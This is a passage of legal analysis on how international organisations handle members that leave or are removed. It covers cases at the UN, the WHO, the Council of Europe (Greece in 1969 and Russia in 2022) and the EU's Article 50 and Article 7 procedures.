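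The governments behind the statement were inconsistent. Schwelb (1967) notes in *Withdrawal from the United Nations* that the Soviet delegation publicly defended withdrawal as a right of every sovereign state, although a Soviet delegate had sat on the subcommittee that unanimously opposed such a right. British delegates thought the right was implicit in the Charter. Lawyers have disagreed about the statement ever since. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen rejected a right to withdraw, and Schwelb adds the supporting argument that members accept the Charter's obligations when they join and cannot simply repudiate them. Others, including Georg Schwarzenberger and Fernand Dehousse, regarded the statement as part of the UN's own law.

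The second view fits better with the later test in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, which depends on whether the parties meant to allow withdrawal. A formal explanation from the drafting conference is close to the best possible evidence of that intention. But the statement describes what the organisation would refrain from doing, and does not settle how much notice a member must give, who judges the circumstances, or what happens to the member's debts.

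Indonesia is the only member to have announced its withdrawal from the United Nations. President Sukarno's government was in armed conflict with neighbouring Malaysia and objected to Malaysia's election to the Security Council. It told the Secretary-General on 31 December 1964 that it was leaving. In its formal letter, which the United Nations circulated in January 1965, Indonesia said it had already withdrawn from the UN in New York on 1 January. It requested a delay only for its mission, which was to keep its official status until 1 March.

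The UN did not declare Indonesia's withdrawal valid or invalid. In a 1966 memorandum, its legal office recalled that the Secretary-General had consulted the members, expressed regret and hoped for Indonesia's return. Neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly took formal action. On 1 March 1965, UN staff removed the Indonesian flag and name-plate. They stopped listing Indonesia as a member, and that December the Assembly left it out of the scale of dues for the following years.

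Sukarno lost power during 1966. On 19 September Indonesia announced by telegram that it would "resume full co-operation". The legal office suggested that Indonesia had never left, and that its absence had been only a "cessation of co-operation". On 28 September the president of the Assembly invited Indonesia's delegates to take their seats, and nobody formally objected.

It mattered whether Indonesia had withdrawn or merely stopped cooperating, because a former member must apply again under Article 4 of the Charter, which requires another Security Council recommendation and is therefore subject to a veto. A member that had only stopped cooperating could return without reapplying, but it owed something for the time it was away. The Secretary-General negotiated a payment with Indonesia, and the Assembly dealt with it that December.

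The reinterpretation fits badly with what the UN did in 1965, when it treated Indonesia as having left for nearly every practical purpose. It was still useful, and it leaves the legal question open, because governments can cite Indonesia's departure as a precedent for leaving the UN permanently, or its return as a precedent against doing so.

### South Africa and the credentials route

The UN has never expelled a member. The closest attempt was in October 1974, when African states asked the Security Council to recommend expelling South Africa for apartheid and its continued occupation of Namibia. Ten members voted in favour and two abstained. The ten votes would have been enough, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed the proposal. They argued that the UN would have more influence over South Africa if it remained a member.

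The majority in the General Assembly then used the credentials process to exclude South Africa's delegation. Each delegation to the Assembly must present credentials, a letter in which its head of state, head of government or foreign minister names the delegates. The Assembly had rejected South Africa's credentials every year since 1970, but its presidents had treated the rejection as a condemnation and let the delegates stay. On 12 November 1974 the president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that the latest rejection meant South Africa's delegation could no longer take part. Members challenged the ruling, and the Assembly upheld it by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions.

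The UN's chief lawyer had set out the objection in 1970. The Assembly checks credentials to confirm that delegates represent their government, or to choose between rival governments. If it rejects valid credentials to keep a member out, it suspends that member's rights without the Security Council action and recommendation that Article 5 requires. Bouteflika replied that the ruling concerned only the Assembly's internal rules. South Africa was still a member of the UN, and the Assembly had not affected its rights in other bodies.

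The objection is the stronger argument. Most members' main rights are their seat and vote in the Assembly, so removing them indefinitely is hard to distinguish from suspension. The reply is correct that the decision was limited, since South Africa could still speak in the Security Council and did so many times afterwards. The Assembly also had few alternatives once three permanent members had blocked the procedure in the Charter.

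South Africa returned to the Assembly in June 1994, after its first election open to all races. It had stopped paying its dues, and in 1995 the Assembly released it from the debt for its two decades of exclusion. Nobody can say how much the exclusion contributed to the end of apartheid, because South Africa also faced an arms embargo, economic sanctions and a mass movement at home.

Whether states can exclude a member from the General Assembly by rejecting its credentials depends on who is willing to retaliate. When some states tried to exclude Israel this way in 1982, the United States announced that it would walk out of the Assembly and withhold its payments, and the attempt failed. South Africa had supporters with vetoes in the Security Council, but none was prepared to leave the Assembly on its behalf.

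Governments returned to improvised sanctions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Outcasting the Aggressor* (Buscemi, 2022) found that several technical organisations restricted Russia's participation although their rules did not clearly allow it. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, for example, suspended Russia by 18 votes to 1 with 1 abstention, although its founding treaty permits suspension only for unpaid contributions. Buscemi doubts that courts will settle whether such measures are lawful, because political organs control the process and the affected member has no formal way to appeal. The lack of a formal appeal had also left Bouteflika's ruling in place for twenty years.

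### Suspension from the Human Rights Council

The General Assembly can suspend members of the Human Rights Council, one of its subsidiary bodies, and no state can veto the suspension. The Assembly elects the Council's 47 members for three-year terms. Resolution 60/251, by which the Assembly created the Council in 2006, allows it, by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, to suspend a member that commits gross and systematic violations of human rights. The suspended state loses its rights in the Human Rights Council but keeps its seat in the Assembly and all its other rights at the UN.

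The Assembly first used the power on 1 March 2011 against Libya, whose leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was violently suppressing an uprising. The Human Rights Council had recommended the step a few days earlier. Libya's diplomats in Geneva had already broken with Gaddafi, so nobody there defended the government, and the Assembly acted without a vote. It restored Libya's rights that November because Gaddafi's government had fallen, so the case is poor evidence on whether losing a seat can change a government's behaviour.

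Suspending Russia was much harder. On 7 April 2022, after reports that Russian troops had killed civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, the Assembly suspended Russia by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions, as Buscemi records. The UN does not count abstentions as votes, so the proposal needed 78 votes, two-thirds of the 117 cast. The 93 votes in favour were 79% of those cast, but they came from less than half of the UN's 193 members. If the rule had required two-thirds of the whole membership, as some charters do, the proposal would have needed 129 votes and failed.

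After the vote, Russia's deputy ambassador announced that his country had already decided that day to give up its seat. Ukraine's ambassador replied that nobody can resign after being fired. Buscemi places the withdrawal after the suspension. Russia could have resigned earlier without much legal difficulty, since the United States had given up its seat mid-term in 2018, but Russia announced its decision only after losing the vote.

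The order of events had little effect on Russia's position, since it lost its vote either way. A suspended member keeps its seat, but Russia's resignation created a vacancy, and the Assembly elected the Czech Republic to fill it in May 2022. Russia stood for a new term in October 2023 and lost.

Russia also announced that it was leaving the World Tourism Organization just before the members debated suspending it, and it tried to leave the Council of Europe before it was expelled. Buscemi explains this pattern by reputation, since a government that leaves can avoid some of the stigma and tell its own public that it chose to go. Suspension is supposed to keep a member under the other members' influence, but it cannot do so if the member can leave at once.

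### The World Health Organization's inactive members

The WHO's 1946 constitution has no withdrawal clause, and its only sanction against members is to suspend their voting privileges and services. Article 7 allows the World Health Assembly, in which all members sit, to do this if a member does not pay its dues or "in other exceptional circumstances". The Assembly used the second ground against South Africa in 1964. A year later it adopted an amendment that would have let it exclude a member for deliberate racial discrimination, but too few members ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

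In February 1949 the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia, which had separate seats, notified the WHO that they were leaving. By the end of 1950 six of the Soviet Union's European allies and the Nationalist government of China had done the same. The Director-General, Brock Chisholm, replied that the WHO's constitution did not provide for withdrawal, and the WHO kept all of these states as "inactive" members.

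The UN would later take the same approach with Indonesia, but the WHO adopted it from the start. When the Soviet Union and most of its allies began to return in the second half of the 1950s, they did not need to apply for admission. The Health Assembly charged them a token 5% of their dues for the years they had missed. Keeping their membership open therefore cost the other members nearly all of those dues.

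When Congress approved US membership of the WHO in June 1948, it noted that the organisation's constitution had no exit clause and reserved a right to leave on one year's notice, with the proviso that the United States would meet its financial obligations in full for the organisation's current fiscal year. A reservation to an organisation's founding treaty needs the other members' acceptance. The Health Assembly unanimously accepted the US ratification on these terms in July 1948, which gave the United States an exit clause that the other members do not have.

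The United States first used its right to withdraw from the World Health Organization in July 2020, when President Donald Trump's government gave notice during the COVID-19 pandemic. The notice had almost six months left when President Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and revoked it the same day. The waiting period gave the United States time to reverse its decision, as the League's had for Spain, but only because an election fell within it. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and gave notice again, and this time the government did not change before the notice period ended. The US government declared the withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026.

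The United States left the WHO without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, which came to about $260 million. US officials argued that the 1948 resolution does not make payment a precondition for leaving. Critics say the proviso does, which would make the withdrawal defective until the United States pays. The wording supports either reading. "Provided, however" normally introduces a condition, but Congress did not specify a deadline or what should happen if the United States did not pay.

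Even on the US reading, the United States still owes the debt. The proviso covers at least the current year's dues, and the general rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention preserves the rest. (The United States has signed but not ratified the Convention, although it accepts much of it as customary law.) But the WHO can no longer press for payment by threatening to suspend the US vote.

The WHO's secretariat regretted the United States' decision to leave and referred the questions it raised to the organisation's governing bodies. Treating the United States as "inactive", as the WHO had treated the Soviet Union, would be harder to justify, because the United States reserved the right to leave when it joined and the Health Assembly accepted this. Argentina, which announced in February 2025 that it would also leave, is closer to the Soviet case because it joined without such a reservation.

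### The US withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The 66 bodies are of very different kinds, and what it means to leave one depends on its kind.

The most important treaty on the list is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 agreement that underlies later climate treaties. Under its ordinary exit clause, a withdrawal takes effect no earlier than one year after the UN receives the notice. The order itself did not end US participation, and the United States remains a party until at least January 2027. In July 2025 the United States separately announced its withdrawal from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. That withdrawal is due to take effect on 31 December 2026, since under UNESCO's constitution withdrawals take effect at the end of the calendar year after the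 one in which the member gives notice.

Many of the UN bodies on the list, such as UN Women and the UN Population Fund, have no separate membership to end, because states belong to the UN as a whole. For UN bodies, the order therefore defines withdrawal as ending participation and funding, as far as US law allows. This resembles Indonesia's "cessation of co-operation", but it applies only to selected parts of the organisation, and the United States can reverse it at any time.

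The United States has not left the UN, so it still owes its share of the regular budget, which pays for some of the bodies it is boycotting. Secretary-General António Guterres made this point the day after the order. Under Article 17 of the Charter, the General Assembly divides the UN's expenses among its members, and a member has no right to deduct expenses it objects to. If the United States withholds enough to fall two full years behind, it would lose its vote in the General Assembly under Article 19 but keep its veto in the Security Council.

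## The Council of Europe: Greece in 1969 and Russia in 2022

Unlike the UN Charter, the founding treaty of the Council of Europe provides for both withdrawal and expulsion. To expel a state, the members first ask it to withdraw.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union. Ten western European states founded it in 1949, and by early 2022 it had 47 members. The Committee of Ministers makes its decisions, and each member state has one vote there, cast by its foreign minister or a deputy. A Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, advises the Committee. Every member must also be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that lets individuals bring cases against governments before the European Court of Human Rights.

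### How the Statute joins leaving and removal

Under Article 7 of the Statute of the Council of Europe (1949), a member can withdraw without giving a reason by notifying the Secretary General. If it gives notice in the first nine months of the financial year, which is the calendar year, it leaves at the end of that year. If it gives notice later, it leaves at the end of the following year. The notice period therefore ranges from three months, for notice given on 30 September, to fifteen months, for notice given a day later.

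Article 8 applies to a member that has "seriously violated" Article 3, which requires members to accept the rule of law and human rights and to cooperate sincerely in the Council's work. The Committee of Ministers may suspend the member's rights of representation and request it to withdraw under Article 7. If the member does not comply, the Committee may decide that its membership has ceased, from a date the Committee chooses. A 1951 resolution requires the Committee to consult the Assembly before making the request.

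A single grave act is enough under Article 8, whereas the IMF can remove a member only if its failure persists.

Article 20 does not list Article 8 among the matters that need a special majority, so the general rule applies. Suspension or expulsion needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all the members. With 47 members, it took 32 votes if everyone voted, but 24 could be enough if many abstained, and no state had a veto. Admitting a member is harder, because it always requires two-thirds of all the members. *With or Without You* (Steininger, 2021) gives this higher threshold for suspension and expulsion as well, but the Statute sets it only for admissions.

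The Statute does not define a serious violation, and for decades the members avoided finding one. Cowell (2025), in *Council of Europe Expulsion and the European Convention on Human Rights*, lists events that did not lead to action under Article 8, including Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, its military coup in 1980 and Russia's war with Georgia in 2008.

### Greece leaves before the vote

In April 1967 army officers seized power in Greece shortly before an election and imposed martial law. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands took Greece to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before they could reach the Court. In January 1969 the Assembly declared that the regime was seriously violating the conditions of membership. In May the Committee of Ministers gave Greece until December to return to democratic practice.

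That autumn the Commission's report leaked to the press. It ran to about 1,200 pages and found that the regime had tortured and arbitrarily detained people. According to Steininger, the change in public opinion influenced even Britain and West Germany, which had been reluctant to expel Greece.

The Committee met on 12 December 1969 to decide whether to suspend Greece. Before it could vote, the Greek foreign minister, Panayotis Pipinelis, announced that Greece was withdrawing from the Council and denouncing the Convention. The Committee dropped the suspension procedure the same day, on the understanding that Greece would take no further part in the Council's activities.

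Greece had given notice in the last three months of 1969, so it remained a member until 31 December 1970. Its duties under the Convention ended earlier, on 13 June 1970, because the Convention has its own exit clause, which requires six months' notice. Greece was therefore not bound by the Council's main human rights treaty for its last six and a half months as a member.

Under the Convention's exit clause, now Article 58, a state remains answerable for anything it did before its denunciation took effect. In April 1970 Denmark, Norway and Sweden relied on this clause to bring a second case against Greece, over a mass arrest and court martial of opponents of the regime. Greece disputed the Commission's jurisdiction and refused to cooperate, although it had earlier acknowledged a letter from the Council setting out the country's continuing duties.

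The regime collapsed in July 1974 after backing a coup in Cyprus that led to the Turkish invasion, and Greece rejoined the Council that November. Steininger treats the case as a success because the Council protected its authority and Greece later regained full membership. The case is much weaker evidence that isolation shortened the dictatorship, which lasted more than four years after the withdrawal. Cowell cites a commentator who observed in 1971 that the exit had looked like a victory but had become an obstacle, because the Council had no obvious next step.

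### Milder sanctions against Russia, 2014 to 2019

Russia joined the Council in February 1996, despite the war in Chechnya. Many people doubted that it met the Council's standards, but its supporters expected membership to encourage reform. In 2000 the Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights because of Chechnya (Strasbourg Observers, 2022). It restored them in January 2001.

In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the Assembly again took away the Russian delegation's vote. It also barred the delegation from its leading bodies and election observation missions. It did this by reviewing the delegation's credentials, much as the UN General Assembly had done with South Africa. Russia kept its seat on the Committee of Ministers and was still bound by the Convention.

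In retaliation, Russia sent the Assembly no credentials from 2016 and stopped paying its budget contribution, one of the largest, in 2017. By 2018 it was also demanding that the Assembly permanently give up the power to take such rights from any delegation, according to the European Stability Initiative's *Why Russia had to be expelled from the Council of Europe*. Article 9 of the Statute allows the Committee of Ministers to suspend a member that does not pay, but the Committee did not use this power.

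In June 2019, after five years of partial sanctions, the Assembly gave way and changed its rules so that it could no longer suspend a delegation's rights to vote, speak and be represented. Russia returned with full rights while still holding Crimea. The legal basis for the sanctions had also been weak, since the Council's own lawyers had concluded in 2018 that the Assembly could not suspend all of a member's rights without the Committee of Ministers.

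The two bodies then agreed on a joint procedure, which the Assembly adopted in January 2020. Senior officials would visit the member within four weeks. The Secretary General would spend the next eight weeks drafting a list of reforms with deadlines, and the member would have about nine months to carry them out. The Committee would consider removal under Article 8 only after these steps.

### Nineteen days in 2022

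On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the Committee of Ministers called on Russia to stop its military operations. On 25 February, after an exchange of views with the Assembly, the Committee suspended Russia's rights of representation in both bodies with immediate effect. It did not use the new procedure for the suspension, which Poland and Ukraine had proposed. Taylor, writing for the news site Exit, quotes a source with knowledge of the vote who said that Russia and Armenia voted against, Turkey abstained and Azerbaijan did not attend.

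On 1 March the Court told Russia to refrain from attacks on civilians (Csúri, *Russian Federation Ceases to be a Member of the CoE*, 2022). The next day the Committee explained the effects of the suspension. Russia lost its seats but still had to pay its contributions and comply with the Convention (Council of Europe, *Resolution CM/Res(2022)1 on legal and financial consequences of the suspension*, 2022). The Russian judge stayed on the Court, which continued to hear cases against Russia.

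On 10 March the Committee asked the Assembly for its opinion on taking further measures, and Russia announced that it would no longer take part in the Council. On 15 March the Assembly debated a draft opinion urging the Committee to request Russia's immediate withdrawal and, if Russia refused, to end its membership at the earliest possible date. During the debate a letter arrived from Moscow stating that Russia was withdrawing from the Council and intended to denounce the Convention. The Assembly's president, Tiny Kox, told members that their process would continue, and that evening they unanimously adopted the opinion that Russia could no longer be a member.

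The Committee met the next morning, 16 March. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)2 on the cessation of the membership of the Russian Federation* (2022) records that the Committee noted the Russian letter but decided, "in the context of the procedure launched under Article 8", that Russia ceased to be a member that day.

### What the removal changed

Russia had given notice of withdrawal in the first nine months of the year, so this would have taken effect on 31 December 2022. Removal ended its membership nine and a half months earlier. This made little difference to the Council's meetings, because the suspension already kept Russia out of them.

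Removal prevented Russia from reversing its withdrawal. Otherwise, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Russia could have revoked its notice as late as December and remained a suspended member. To return now, it needs an invitation backed by two-thirds of the 46 remaining members, or 31 votes. Removal also meant that Russia owed its 2022 contribution only up to 16 March, about a fifth of the year. If it had withdrawn in December, it would have owed the full amount.

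The legal basis for the removal is doubtful. Article 8 lets the Committee end a state's membership if the state does not comply with a request to withdraw under Article 7. The Committee made no such request when it suspended Russia in the Council of Europe's *Situation in Ukraine* (2022), or afterwards, and by 16 March Russia had already given notice of withdrawal under Article 7. On a strict reading, the condition for removal was never met, and Russia should have remained a suspended member until the end of the year.

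Jörg Polakiewicz, the Council's chief legal adviser, later compared Russia to a member of a tennis club. He argued that someone who resigns can serve out the notice period, but that the club would end the membership of someone who set fire to the clubhouse. The analogy shows why an organisation would want the power to expel a member that has already given notice, but not that the Statute grants it. A better argument is that Article 8 leaves the date to the Committee, and that a member should not be able to delay its removal for up to fifteen months by giving notice just before the vote. Neither the Committee nor the Assembly published its legal reasoning. Cowell attributes the choice to the Assembly's members, who overwhelmingly wanted to make a symbolic statement by expelling Russia. Russia wanted to leave anyway, so it had little reason to contest the date.

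### Duties that outlasted membership

The Convention on Human Rights is a separate treaty, so leaving the Council did not settle when the Convention would cease to bind Russia. Article 58 of the Convention requires a state that denounces the treaty to give six months' notice. It also says that a state that ceases to be a member of the Council ceases to be a party to the Convention "under the same conditions". The drafters did not discuss how this would work after an expulsion. The words could mean that the Convention stops binding the state as soon as its membership ends, or that the six-month period applies here too.

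On 16 March 2022 the Court's president suspended work on all applications against Russia while the judges considered when Russia would cease to be a party to the Convention. On 22 March the full Court settled on 16 September 2022, six months after Russia's removal from the Council rather than six months after its letter, as ECHR Blog (2022) reported. Applying the six-month period makes sense because otherwise a government could escape the Convention's notice period by getting itself expelled from the Council.

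| | Greece | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 December 1969 | 15 March 2022 |
| End of membership under Article 7 | 31 December 1970 | 31 December 2022 |
| Actual end of membership | 31 December 1970 | 16 March 2022 |
| End of duties under the Convention | 13 June 1970 | 16 September 2022 |
| Return | November 1974 | None |

Removal may even have shortened the time Russia was bound by the Convention. If Russia had stayed in the Council until 31 December and had not separately denounced the Convention, it would have been bound at least until then, through three and a half more months of the war. However, Russia could have avoided this by formally denouncing the Convention in March, and its letter had said it intended to denounce it.

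The Committee set out Russia's remaining duties in the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)3 on legal and financial consequences of the cessation of membership* (2022). The Court can still decide cases about anything Russia did up to 16 September 2022, including those already pending. Russia must carry out the resulting judgments and pay its arrears. It remained a party to the Council treaties open to non-members, but its participation in most treaties reserved for members ended on 16 March.

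In practice Russia stopped cooperating. In June 2022 its parliament passed legislation to end the Court's jurisdiction. The Court has continued to hear cases without Russia's participation, and in July 2025 it found Russia responsible for widespread violations in Ukraine up to the September 2022 cut-off. Such judgments establish the facts and what Russia owes the victims, but if Russia ignores the judgments, the Council can no longer withhold membership rights in response.

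### Did Russia have a chance to answer?

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of the law of international organisations, criticised the procedure in Völkerrechtsblog in May 2022. He objected that Article 8 and the Committee's rules give an accused member no chance to respond to the allegations, and that the member learns of its suspension only when the Secretary General notifies it. The member also cannot appeal, because the Statute has no clause on settling disputes about its application. Magliveras argued that every member of an international organisation has a right of reply, especially one accused of violating the organisation's basic principles.

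The Statute does not mention a hearing, but it gives every member a seat and a vote on the Committee, and Article 8 does not exclude the accused member from the meeting that considers its suspension. If Taylor's source is correct that Russia voted on 25 February, its representative was in the room and could presumably have spoken. This is still much less than the hearing that the IMF guarantees, because the Committee met only a day after the invasion began.

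The objection is stronger for 16 March, when the suspension kept Russia out of the meeting that ended its membership. Magliveras considered the possible defence that a suspended member could not have attended, and dismissed it as legalistic. The Committee's resolution of 2 March supports him, because it allowed Russia to attend meetings about the Court's judgments to give and receive information, without a vote. The Committee could have made the same arrangement for the meeting on removal. The IMF makes a similar exception for its suspended members.

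Defenders of the removal can argue, with good reason, that a hearing would not have changed the outcome. The invasion was public, Russia had said on 10 March that it would no longer take part, and by 16 March it had announced that it was leaving. In the earlier case, Greece turned down an invitation in early 1970 to join the Committee's discussion of the Commission's report, replying that it had "no intention whatsoever" of doing so. But this does not justify a rule that omits a hearing, because the next accused member may dispute the facts and want to stay. The joint procedure of 2020 would give such a member a visit and months of talks, but the Committee can bypass it, as it did in 2022.

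### The cost to citizens and the cost to the Council

Removing a state from a human rights organisation also harms people who had no part in the violation. The Human Rights House Foundation's *Addressing Russia's human rights crisis following its exclusion* called Russia's removal a tragedy for Russian citizens, whose last legal protector had been the Court. A few years earlier, when Russia was threatening to leave, the Court's president had warned of a huge setback for human rights and noted that about 12,000 cases against Russia were pending.

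Cowell also argues that the Vienna Convention's exception for humanitarian treaties is meant to stop states from responding to a breach at the expense of the people a treaty protects. Expelling a state from the Council can harm those people, because it also ends the state's participation in the Convention on Human Rights.

How much Russians lost depends on how much the Strasbourg Court could do for them. In 2015 Russia gave its Constitutional Court the power to declare Strasbourg judgments unenforceable. By early 2021 Russia had yet to implement 223 leading judgments (those that identify a new or systemic problem), more than any other member. The Strasbourg Court had not stopped the decline of human rights in Russia, but it could still record violations and help individuals in cases that the authorities did not regard as sensitive.

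Keeping Russia had also harmed the Council. To bring it back in 2019, the Assembly gave up its main sanction without getting a withdrawal from Crimea in return. Less than three years later, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of another member. If the Council had continued to treat Russia as a member in good standing, it would have had difficulty convincing any other government that Article 3 mattered.

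Suspension kept Russia out of the Council's meetings while its citizens could still go to the Court, so it seemed to avoid this choice. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, defended it on these grounds in *Decision by the Council of Europe Committee of Ministers* (2022). But the arrangement lasted only 18 days before Russia gave notice that it was leaving, and its letter cited the suspension as one of the reasons. Russians would then have lost access to the Court for new violations even if the Committee had not removed their country, and the removal brought that loss forward by a few months at most. The suspension may have harmed them more, if Russia would otherwise have stayed.

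## The European Union: a right to leave, a power to suspend, no power to expel

Unlike the Council of Europe, which expelled Russia, the European Union (EU) has no power to expel a member. Its treaties let a member leave and let the other members suspend some of its rights, including its vote.

Four EU institutions matter here. The European Council consists of the members' presidents and prime ministers. The Council of the EU, usually called "the Council", consists of the members' ministers and takes most decisions. Voters elect the European Parliament directly, and the European Commission is the EU's executive.

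### Leaving against a clock

Under Article 50 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, any member may withdraw "in accordance with its own constitutional requirements". It notifies the European Council and then negotiates a withdrawal agreement, which the Council of the European Union approves by a qualified majority with the European Parliament's consent. Membership ends when the agreement takes effect or, if there is none, two years after the notice. The European Council can extend the two years only unanimously and with the departing state's agreement. The departing state takes no part in the other members' discussions or votes about its exit. To rejoin, it must apply like any new candidate.

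The United Kingdom gave notice on 29 March 2017, nine months after its referendum. If the two sides had not agreed on terms, it would have left automatically on 29 March 2019, as the referring Scottish court pointed out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-621/18* (2018). The deadline put more pressure on the UK than on the EU, because an abrupt exit would have cut the UK off from its largest market, and any of the other 27 governments could veto an extension. When the House of Commons rejected the withdrawal agreement in early 2019, Prime Minister Theresa May had to ask for an extension, and the other leaders chose its length. The UK left on 31 January 2020, after three extensions.

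The United Kingdom could also have halted its withdrawal by revoking its notice, although the EU at first denied this. An official question-and-answer sheet from the European External Action Service called notification "a point of no return". A group of Scottish, British and European parliamentarians, including the Scottish politician Andy Wightman, asked the courts whether notice could be revoked. In December 2018 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a member can revoke its notice unilaterally until the withdrawal agreement takes effect or the negotiating period runs out. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The United Kingdom is free to revoke unilaterally the notification* (2018), the state must decide through a democratic process and communicate its decision in writing, unequivocally and unconditionally. It then remains a member on unchanged terms.

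The Commission and the Council wanted revocation to require the European Council's unanimous approval. They feared that a member might revoke its notice just before the deadline and then give notice again to gain two more years of bargaining. The Court answered that requiring approval could force a state out against its will. It did require the decision to revoke to be unconditional, which gives some protection against tactical revocations. But a government can sincerely decide to stay and change its mind a year later, and the judgment does not prevent a second notice. The result matches the Vienna Convention's general rule on revoking a notice.

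### Three votes to suspend a member

The Treaty of Amsterdam, which took effect in 1999, introduced the power to suspend a member, as Hardt and Sasley record. A preliminary warning stage followed in 2003, after 14 governments had improvised diplomatic sanctions against Austria over a coalition with the far right.

Article 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* now provides for three decisions. The accused state does not vote on any of them, so 26 of the EU's 27 members vote.

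| Decision | Who can propose it | Votes needed | Accused state's hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values | One third of the members, the Parliament or the Commission | Four-fifths of the Council: 21 of 26 | The Council must hear the state |
| There is a serious and persistent breach | One third of the members or the Commission | Unanimity in the European Council: none of the 26 against | The European Council must invite the state's observations |
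| Suspend certain rights, such as the vote in the Council | Not specified | Qualified majority in the Council: 19 of 26, with 65% of their population | None specified |

The first two decisions also need the Parliament's consent. Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) sets the threshold at two-thirds of the votes cast, provided that these come from a majority of all the Parliament's members. Under the same article, abstentions do not prevent a unanimous finding of breach, so a government can block the finding only by voting against it. The third decision needs a qualified majority of 72% of the participating members, representing 65% of their population, under Article 238, reproduced in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016).

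A state's right to be heard under Article 7 weakens as the stakes rise. The article does not mention a further hearing before the Council chooses the penalty, which is when the state might most want to argue that losing its vote would be disproportionate.

The accused state can go to court, however, which neither the IMF nor the Council of Europe allows. Under Article 269, it has one month to challenge a finding, and the Court of Justice has one month to rule. The Court may examine only whether the other members followed the procedure in Article 7, not whether they were right about the breach.

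A suspended member remains bound by all its treaty obligations, so it must still apply EU law, pay into the budget and obey the Court. The Council must consider how a suspension would affect the rights and obligations of people and companies. It can change or lift the measures by the same qualified majority.

### Poland and Hungary

EU institutions have opened the procedure twice. The Commission began the first case in December 2017, after Poland's governing party, Law and Justice, had passed laws that weakened the independence of the courts. Within hours, President Andrzej Duda signed two of the bills the Commission had objected to. Al Majalla's *Europe's Authoritarian Equilibrium* attributes the confidence behind this step to the expectation that Hungary would veto any sanctions.

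The Parliament opened the second case on 12 September 2018, over corruption, judicial independence, media freedom and the rights of minorities and migrants in Hungary under its prime minister, Viktor Orbán. The proposal passed by 448 votes to 197, with 48 abstentions. Hungary sued, arguing that the abstentions should have counted as votes cast. The proposal would then have failed, because two-thirds of all 693 votes is 462, 14 more than it received, while two-thirds of the 645 votes for and against is only 430.

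The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Hungary's challenge to the Parliament resolution in 2021, reasoning that a member who abstains has declined to take a position. The Court's *The Court dismisses Hungary's action against the Parliament resolution* (2021) also describes an immediate legal effect of opening the procedure. EU members normally refuse to consider asylum claims from each other's citizens, but the resolution lifted that bar for Hungarians.

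Neither case got past the first stage. The Council held hearings on both countries but never voted on whether there was a clear risk.

Elections brought more change than the hearings did. A coalition under Donald Tusk replaced the Polish government in December 2023, and the Commission closed the case in May 2024, although few of the promised court reforms had become law. In Hungary, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán on 12 April 2026. By November the new government had changed more than a hundred laws, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac, no u Bruxellesu nema suglasnosti*.

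The Hungarian procedure was nevertheless still open in early December 2026. The Commission cannot close it, as the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, explained in October in Европейская правда's *В ЕК напомнили, что не могут сами прекратить процедуру против Венгрии* (2026). The procedure can close only if the Parliament drops its 2018 proposal or the Council concludes its discussions. Members of the Parliament debated the matter on 24 November and expected to vote in December.

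LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that 480 of the Parliament's 719 members must vote to end the case. That many votes are needed only if every member votes, because the threshold is two-thirds of the votes cast. The centre-right European People's Party, to which Tisza belongs, has 184 members and wants to close the case. The groups to its right have almost 200 and have always opposed the procedure. Together they would be nearly 100 votes short if every member voted, so the result depends on the social democrats and liberals, and on how many members abstain.

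The social democrats and the Greens urged caution in the debate. ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026) reports that Sophie Wilmès, speaking for the liberals, suggested reconsidering the case in order to send Hungary an encouraging message, though not "a blank cheque". Tineke Strik, the Green member who leads the Parliament's work on Hungary, had said in September that she did not expect her report until early 2027. One of her criteria is that Hungary repeal a law restricting children's access to material on homosexuality and gender transition, which the new government had not promised to do.

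### How two governments could protect each other

In January 2016, almost two years before the Polish case began, Orbán announced that Hungary would block any sanctions against Poland. The Polish government promised to do the same for Hungary in 2018.

The EU had 28 members at the time, so 27 could vote on an accused state. A warning needed 22 votes, so blocking it took six governments. Suspending rights after a finding of breach needed 20, so blocking it on numbers alone took eight. Poland and Hungary could not have protected each other at either of these stages, because each had only one vote. But the finding of breach, which came between them, required unanimity, so one vote could block it. Barring the accused state from voting therefore prevents a veto only if that state has no reliable ally.

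The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele proposed a way round this in Verfassungsblog's *Can Poland be Sanctioned by the EU?* (2016). She argued that if the EU opened proceedings against both countries at once, neither should be able to vote on the other, because it would make no sense for a state under warning to judge another accused of the same thing. Critics replied in comments below the post that Article 354 excludes only "the Member State in question". Their reading is closer to the text, but her rule would better serve the article's purpose.

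Both procedures were open from September 2018 to May 2024, but nobody tested her theory. Testing it would have been hard because the Council had never formally warned either country.

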